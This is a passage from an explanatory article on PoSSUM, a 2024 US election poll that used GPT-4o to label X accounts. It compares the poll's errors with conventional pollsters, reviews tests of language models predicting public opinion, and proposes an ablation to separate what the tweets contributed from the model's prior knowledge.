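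The error for people aged 18 to 25 was even larger, at 19.5 points, but Cerina puts less emphasis on it because pollsters use different age groups for young adults. Weighting by income instead of education may have affected the estimate for graduates.

He tested whether PoSSUM followed changes during the campaign, but the result was inconclusive. He estimated only an 18% chance that its national figures moved in the same direction as the polling average, compared with 38% for YouGov's. The dates of the polls in that average only partly overlapped with those of PoSSUM's polls.

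### Third parties and errors that cancel

Across all five polls combined, PoSSUM's state estimates greatly overstated support for the minor candidates, by an average of 3.6 points for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points for Cornel West. Besides the search terms and Kennedy's late endorsement of Trump, Cerina considers two explanations that concern the language model. The model's training data ended when polls still showed strong support for outsiders, so it may have reproduced that earlier level of support. It may also have been poor at inferring who would vote for West, a well-known academic who had never held office.

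These errors probably affected the estimates for Trump and Harris too. Cerina argues that West's inflated support came mostly from Harris, much as if some Democrats had stayed at home. In Wisconsin, the combined polls put Trump's lead between 1 and 6.6 points, but he won by less than one point.

Across all the states, however, the final poll leaned towards Harris by 2.6 points, so taking votes from her reduced its average error. A language model that correctly recognised West's few supporters might have labelled most of the others as Harris voters and increased the lean.

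### Comparison with other pollsters

Cerina compared PoSSUM's final poll with 464 state polls by 137 pollsters, using only the states each pollster had surveyed. PoSSUM's error was close to the average pollster's. It was 3.3 points lower than CNN's, 1.1 lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than that of the *New York Times* and Siena, but 1.4 points higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's.

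This is a good result for a poll whose tweets cost about $200, but a ranking from one election is not very informative. In the six 2026 Senate races that Stevenson compared, the *New York Times* and Siena had the smallest error and Emerson the largest, the reverse of their order here.

Using X may also have helped more in 2024 than it would in other years. Most pollsters underestimated Trump that year, and the people posting about politics on X had become more Republican. A sample with too many Republicans would look accurate in such a year if the weighting did not fully correct the bias. Cerina was surprised that his estimates still leaned towards Harris, but they leaned less than those of the pollsters FiveThirtyEight rated most highly.

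In Cerina's defence, conventional pollsters also use past votes to adjust their samples, and few would want their results compared with a uniform swing. In 2020, even FiveThirtyEight's forecast was less accurate than one. A national sample of 1,056 people cannot measure 51 states well, whatever its source, and PoSSUM was accurate in the states that decided the election. It also estimated the national swing better than YouGov did. If voters had shifted unexpectedly, a forecast based on the previous election's map would have failed, while a poll of social media accounts might have detected the change.

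That defence is reasonable, but it depends on where the 2.5-point swing came from. A pollster's swing comes from respondents' answers about how they would vote, whereas PoSSUM's could have come from the tweets or from assumptions built into the language model about the kinds of people who wrote them.

### Separating the ingredients

Besides the tweets and the language model's training data, the two studies used the following information.

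| Information | 2020 study | 2024 polls |
|---|---|---|
| Past results | 2012 and 2016 results by state, 2016 vote by group | 2020 results in some prompts, the quotas, the weights and the statistical model |
| Polls and surveys | National polling average, daily presidential approval | A 2022 survey used to estimate how each group had voted in 2020 |

There were the most ways for past results to influence the 2024 polls. Those results explain why the estimates ranked the states nearly correctly, but they cannot explain a swing, because a forecast based on them alone would show no change.

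The 2024 forecast relied less on conventional polls than the 2020 one did, which is an important improvement. Its statistical model had no correction that moved the national level towards those polls, so in that respect the tweet-based estimate of the swing was independent of them.

That leaves the tweets and the language model's prior knowledge. Cerina and Duch call it uncomfortable not to know how much each contributes to an estimate, and they tried to find out with the scores for speculative answers. In the final poll, only 377 of the 1,056 accounts had no highly speculative answer, and Cerina got much worse estimates using only those accounts.

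A high score means that an account contains little or no evidence, so if the speculative answers improved the estimates, as he believes, they did so with information from outside the accounts. That would suggest that some of the poll's accuracy came from the language model's general knowledge rather than the tweets. But the smaller sample may explain much of the difference, and an answer about income could be speculative even if the account's tweets made the owner's vote obvious.

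The training data could have contained hints about the swing. By October 2023, when the data ended, journalists had written a great deal about Biden's unpopularity and about Black and Hispanic voters moving towards Trump. A model trained on this reporting could have relied on it when labelling doubtful accounts. But its labels should then also have shown a large shift among Hispanic voters, unless its stereotypes about them were stronger.

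### Asking language models without tweets

Tweets would be unnecessary if language models could predict public opinion unaided. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) tested whether they could, using answers that researchers had collected from the models almost daily during the 2024 campaign. The prompts asked each model to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. They did not include tweets or ask the model to imagine individual voters. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions of nine model versions with five polls from the campaign.

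All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability. The typical prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o, a version of which labelled the accounts for PoSSUM, predicted more than 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and varied with the poll used for comparison. Giving the models access to the internet did not reliably improve their predictions.

These results favour PoSSUM because they make it unlikely that GPT-4o had an accurate picture of the electorate to reproduce. The accounts, the past results or the weighting must have kept PoSSUM's estimates close to reality, but the test cannot show which. It also measured favourability instead of votes, and Parikh and colleagues note that their prompts were simple and not optimised for accuracy. Several models refused to answer, so the nine may not be typical.

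A closer control would describe one voter at a time, as PoSSUM does, but without the tweets. The survey company Verasight has run such tests. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the company's first study gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents and asked it to predict their answers. Verasight concluded that this basic approach failed on every dimension. In later work, adding information about respondents as voters improved predictions of their 2026 midterm vote but worsened predictions of whether they approved of Trump. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic respondents doing badly.

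Researchers are extending such tests to other elections and questions. Snurb (2026) describes a conference talk in which Jana Peters compared ChatGPT's predictions for the 2025 German election with opinion polls. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) prompt a language model to predict the distribution of Americans' answers to policy questions, then check the predictions against a large academic survey. Predictions like these would provide a baseline that a poll of X accounts should beat.

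### The missing comparison

Cerina acknowledges that the language model might have done as well with only a demographic description of each voter, and says this would be troubling. To find out, a researcher would have to run an ablation, which means running several versions of the same poll, each with one ingredient removed and the others unchanged.

| Version | What the language model reads | What a comparison with the full poll would measure |
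|---|---|---|
| Full poll | Profile and recent tweets | |
| Old tweets | The same profile, with tweets from a year earlier | What people's tweets during the campaign add |
| No account | An imaginary voter's age, sex, ethnicity, income, state and past vote | What real accounts add to general knowledge about such voters |
| No language model | Nothing; the forecast is the last result plus the swing in national polls | Whether the whole method improves on free information |

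If the full poll showed a swing of 2.5 points and the imaginary voters produced the same swing, the accounts would have added nothing to the national estimate, however close it was to the result. If the old tweets produced no swing and the recent ones produced 2.5 points, the swing would have come from the tweets posted during the campaign.

The test with old tweets is the most precise because it uses the same people. The margin can easily differ by several points between two separate samples of 1,000 people by chance. Keeping the same people removes most of this variation and lets the researcher see how many labels changed and in which direction. The main extra work is downloading a second set of tweets.

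Nobody can now run a clean version of this test for 2024. Cerina warns that OpenAI has changed GPT-4o in ways it has not documented, and the training data of later models may include the election result. For a clean test, a forecaster would have to run all four versions during a future campaign and publish them before the vote.
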